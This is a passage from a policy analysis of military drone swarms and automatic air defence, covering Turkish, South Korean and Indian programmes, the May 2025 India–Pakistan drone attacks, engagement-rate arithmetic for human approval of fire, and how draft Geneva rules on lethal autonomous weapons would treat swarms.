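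The evidence for Turkey comes mainly from manufacturers. STM has said for years that about 20 Kargu munitions can fly as a group, and in December 2025 Baykar announced that two of its Kızılelma uncrewed jets had flown autonomously in close formation. In its account of Libya, the UN panel did not describe the Kargu-2s as coordinating with one another.

South Korea's army announced plans in 2017 for swarms that would scout North Korean missile sites and attack in wartime. The government set up a Drone Operations Command in September 2023, after five North Korean drones crossed the border in December 2022. The command's duties included strikes as well as surveillance. In January 2026 an advisory panel to the defence ministry recommended dissolving it, after prosecutors accused former president Yoon Suk Yeol of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke a crisis.

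In September 2025 the defence ministry had also announced that it would train 500,000 soldiers to fly drones. That is nearly the opposite of putting one operator in charge of a hundred drones, although an army could want both.

| State | Demonstrated or planned | Bought or in service | Used in combat as a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50-drone formation; strike swarms; "smart mines" | Swarm drones for surveillance and targeting | Not confirmed |
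| Israel | Legion-X | A unit with coordinated drones by 2021 | Reported in Gaza, 2021 |
| Turkey | Groups of about 20 Kargus; two-jet formation | Kargus, but no confirmed swarm | Not confirmed |
| South Korea | Swarms for scouting and attack | No confirmed swarm | None known |

### The drone attacks of May 2025

India's preparations draw heavily on four days of fighting with Pakistan. An Indian air-defence general quoted by Rana said Pakistan launched between 800 and 1,000 drones. Desai writes that India destroyed more than 600. If both are right, roughly 200 to 400 drones are unaccounted for. Some may have crashed, been jammed off course, or returned with pictures.

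These are Indian figures, and Pakistan denied some of the early attacks. Pakistan's forces also shot at drones, including India's Israeli-made Harops. Desai describes the Pakistani drones as commercial models bought at the last minute with help from Turkey and China. He calls the launches "massed", but there is no good evidence that the drones coordinated with each other.

The national totals overstate how busy any one crew was. At a briefing on 9 May, Indian officers said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places the night before, an average of about 8 to 11 per place. One operator taking five seconds over each could check 11 drones in under a minute, even if they all arrived together. Some places surely received many more than the average, though, and a crew may also have been watching for missiles.

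At the same briefing, India accused Pakistan of leaving its civil airspace open while launching drones on 7 May, so that airliners acted as a shield. India said it had restrained its air defences to protect the airliners. If so, someone made a judgement that an automatic mode would have to replace with a speed limit or a no-fire zone.

### How much automatic fire helps

Mass drone attacks are probably the best current argument for automatic fire. The drones are uncrewed and can outnumber the crew defending against them, and a mistaken shot is more likely to destroy equipment, such as a camera, than to kill a person. But most drones are slow, so the defender has more time to respond than against an anti-ship missile.

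Suppose 100 drones approach an air base together at 50 metres a second, and its radar detects them 6 km away, two minutes before they arrive. The base's rocket launchers have a range of 2.5 km, so they can fire during the last 50 seconds. Each launcher needs two seconds per drone. Each operator needs five seconds to approve a shot but can start as soon as the radar detects the group. The table excludes misses and the rockets' flight time.

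| Launchers | Operators | Drones engaged with approval | Drones engaged automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 24 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

With one launcher, requiring human approval barely reduces the number of engagements, because the operator can start approving shots 70 seconds before the drones come within range. With four launchers and one operator, it reduces the number by 76. Adding three operators restores nearly all of these engagements, provided that the operators can divide the targets without checking any twice. Automatic fire therefore makes the most difference on a ship or at a small outpost, where there is no room for more operators, or with weapons that can engage several drones a second.

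India is developing faster weapons. In April 2025 DRDO tested a laser against drones, and a few days after the fighting ended in May, Solar Defence and Aerospace tested Bhargavastra, a launcher for small rockets. Its maker says it can detect small drones at least 6 km away and hit them at up to 2.5 km, and that each unguided rocket has a lethal radius of 20 metres. One rocket could destroy several drones at once, including most of the drones in DRDO's own tight grid, but it could also destroy a friendly drone flying 15 metres from its target.

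Cost is another reason for such weapons. Rana (2026) explains in *How the Indian Air Force is preparing for drone warfare* that an attacker can send drones worth a few lakh rupees each to use up interceptors worth crores. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million, so a 5-lakh drone might draw a missile that costs 40 times as much. This is a strong argument for cheap rockets, guns and lasers, but not for automatic fire, since human approval doesn't make an interceptor more expensive. Human approval may even save money if the operator recognises decoys. Attack drones are not always cheap, however. India's 840 cost an average of nearly 1.9 crore rupees each, though the contracts may cover other equipment.

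Decoys are a particular problem for automatic defences. If a battery fires at everything that matches its target profile, an attacker can cheaply use up its ammunition. CENJOWS's *The Drone Frontier* (2026) discusses using deception to suppress air defences, and India reportedly flew target drones in May 2025 to draw a response from Pakistani air-defence crews.

Civilian drones can also match the profile. India had more than 29,500 registered drones in early 2025, according to Desai, and about two-thirds of its certified models were for farming. A crop sprayer near the border is small and flies low and slowly, like many attack drones. A government can remove most of the risk in wartime by grounding civilian drones, but it can't easily do this during a surprise attack. The air force has shown a system called Vayu UTtaM for tracking drones in crowded airspace, which should help if civilian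 drones identify themselves reliably.

Human crews can still shoot down some drones. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power think tank, reports that in August 2026 the Indian Air Force finished a week-long exercise in which helicopter crews practised hunting drones with live missiles and rockets. A crew can follow a drone and look at it before firing. This approach suits a few drones that have slipped past the radars, but a handful of helicopters could not stop 100 arriving together.

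Automatic fire would also have helped South Korea little in December 2022, when its forces failed to shoot down any of the five North Korean drones that entered its airspace. One came close to the presidential office in Seoul. The drones were small and hard to track, and the army was reluctant to fire over built-up areas. With only five targets, the operators had time to decide whether to fire, but they needed better radars and a safer way to bring down a drone over a city.

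### Attackers and defenders as each other's reason

Work on the Indian army's roadmap began after the May 2025 fighting, ThePrint reports. In it, the army asks for both strike swarms and defences against swarms. The military describes its preparations as a response to others. *A Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of the Drone Threat to India* (Saxena, 2026) sets out the threat from China and Pakistan in a war on several fronts. Before a large exercise in October 2025, an air marshal told DW that India was testing drones and counter-drone systems to make its air defences "completely robust". The exercise was called Cold Start, also the usual name for an Indian plan to attack Pakistan quickly.

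Pakistan can reason in the same way about India's 840 attack drones. Desai expects Pakistan, China and Turkey to learn from 2025 and improve their drones, and wants India to prepare better defences and "enhance offensive response options". Each step is reasonable for the state that takes it, but together they give both sides more weapons that act by themselves and more reason to keep them switched on. In The Cipher Brief, retired American officers describe a similar race between swarms and the technology to counter them.

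Turkey's role is awkward for the Geneva talks. If Desai is right about the suppliers, Turkish drones helped give India a case for automatic defence, and Israeli munitions gave Pakistan a similar one. Turkey and Israel could then each cite attacks by foreign drones to justify their own automatic defences.

Even if attacking swarms were banned, there would still be a case for automatic defence. The Pakistani drones of 2025 did not need to coordinate or choose targets to keep Indian crews busy. A drone that flies to coordinates entered by a person falls outside the Geneva characterization, but 1,000 such drones can still overload a defence. A limit on swarms would nevertheless keep the problem from getting worse, because drones that coordinate can search for gaps in a defence and converge on its weakest point.

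### Interceptors that can hit the ground

An interceptor drone destroys another drone by ramming it or exploding beside it. If it misses, it may be able to turn and try again, which a shell cannot do. It also costs much less than an anti-aircraft missile, so a base could keep dozens ready and launch them as a swarm.

A small, fast interceptor drone with a camera and a warhead can also attack a truck. Suppose a base's interceptors destroy an incoming wave of drones, and six are left in the air with ten minutes of battery. At 50 metres a second they could fly 30 km, perhaps far enough to cross the border and reach the vehicle that launched the attack. The vehicle is a legitimate target, and hitting it might prevent a second wave. But it has a crew, it may be parked in a village, and destroying it could start a war if the countries are not already fighting one.

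The interceptors are still protecting the base, but their target is now on the ground, has people in or near it, and is not seconds from hitting the base. In that strike, the swarm is acting as an attack drone, and the reasons for letting it fire automatically at other drones do not apply.

A state could keep an interceptor defensive by giving it a fuse that arms only above 50 metres, a charge too small to damage a vehicle, or a net instead of a warhead. Such limits are harder to reverse than software settings, but they have drawbacks. An altitude limit, for example, lets low-flying drones through. An army short of drones would also be tempted to buy a model that can both intercept drones and strike ground targets.

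### Swarms in the Geneva text

The Geneva text has no separate rules for swarms, and governments do not agree on a definition. The Pakistani think tank IPRI (2025) compares an American definition based on "limited human intervention" with a Pentagon definition that describes groups fighting "as a coherent whole". It warns that differing definitions could lead to inconsistent rules and uneven accountability.

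No paper on UNODA's list of documents for the 2026 sessions mentions swarms in its title, though most of the working papers' titles only name whoever submitted them. Persi Paoli and colleagues' scenarios for wars between states include 29 cases, from mine warfare to a high-speed drone threat to an air base, and none mentions a swarm in its title.

The general wording of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS covers swarms because it describes a "combination of one or more weapons" and other technology. A swarm can divide the critical functions among its members. If one drone identifies a target, a second selects it and a third strikes, only the group as a whole performs all three functions. A later draft replaced "functionally integrated" with components that "operate together", which describes a swarm even better. Israel said the change addressed several of its earlier concerns, according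 to the machine-made UN transcript.

If a swarm counts as one weapon, a commander with permission to activate one system might release 100 warheads, so a limit on the number of systems would be a weak constraint. The limit on the number of engagements is more useful, provided it applies to the whole swarm.

The chair's rule on groups of targets, as given in the machine-made United Nations transcript, also applies to swarms. If an officer finds a particular column of 30 vehicles and orders a swarm to attack it at a set time, the swarm apparently stays outside the characterization of LAWS, even if the drones divide the vehicles among themselves. If the officer instead orders the swarm to destroy any armoured vehicle in the valley, it is a LAWS, even if it finds the same 30 vehicles.

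The rule also lets a defender avoid the attention problem, because an operator can order the engagement of a whole formation of 100 drones with one decision instead of 100. But an order given after a two-second glance would still formally comply, so compliance shows only that a person chose the group, not that they looked at it carefully.

A swarm can also change after an operator approves fire. Desai describes Chinese work on drones that fly joined together and split apart in mid-air. An operator could approve fire at six objects that split into 18 within ten seconds. The defender could fairly argue that all 18 belong to the formation the operator chose, but could not argue this for a nineteenth object that had been flying nearby and that the software added to the targets by itself.
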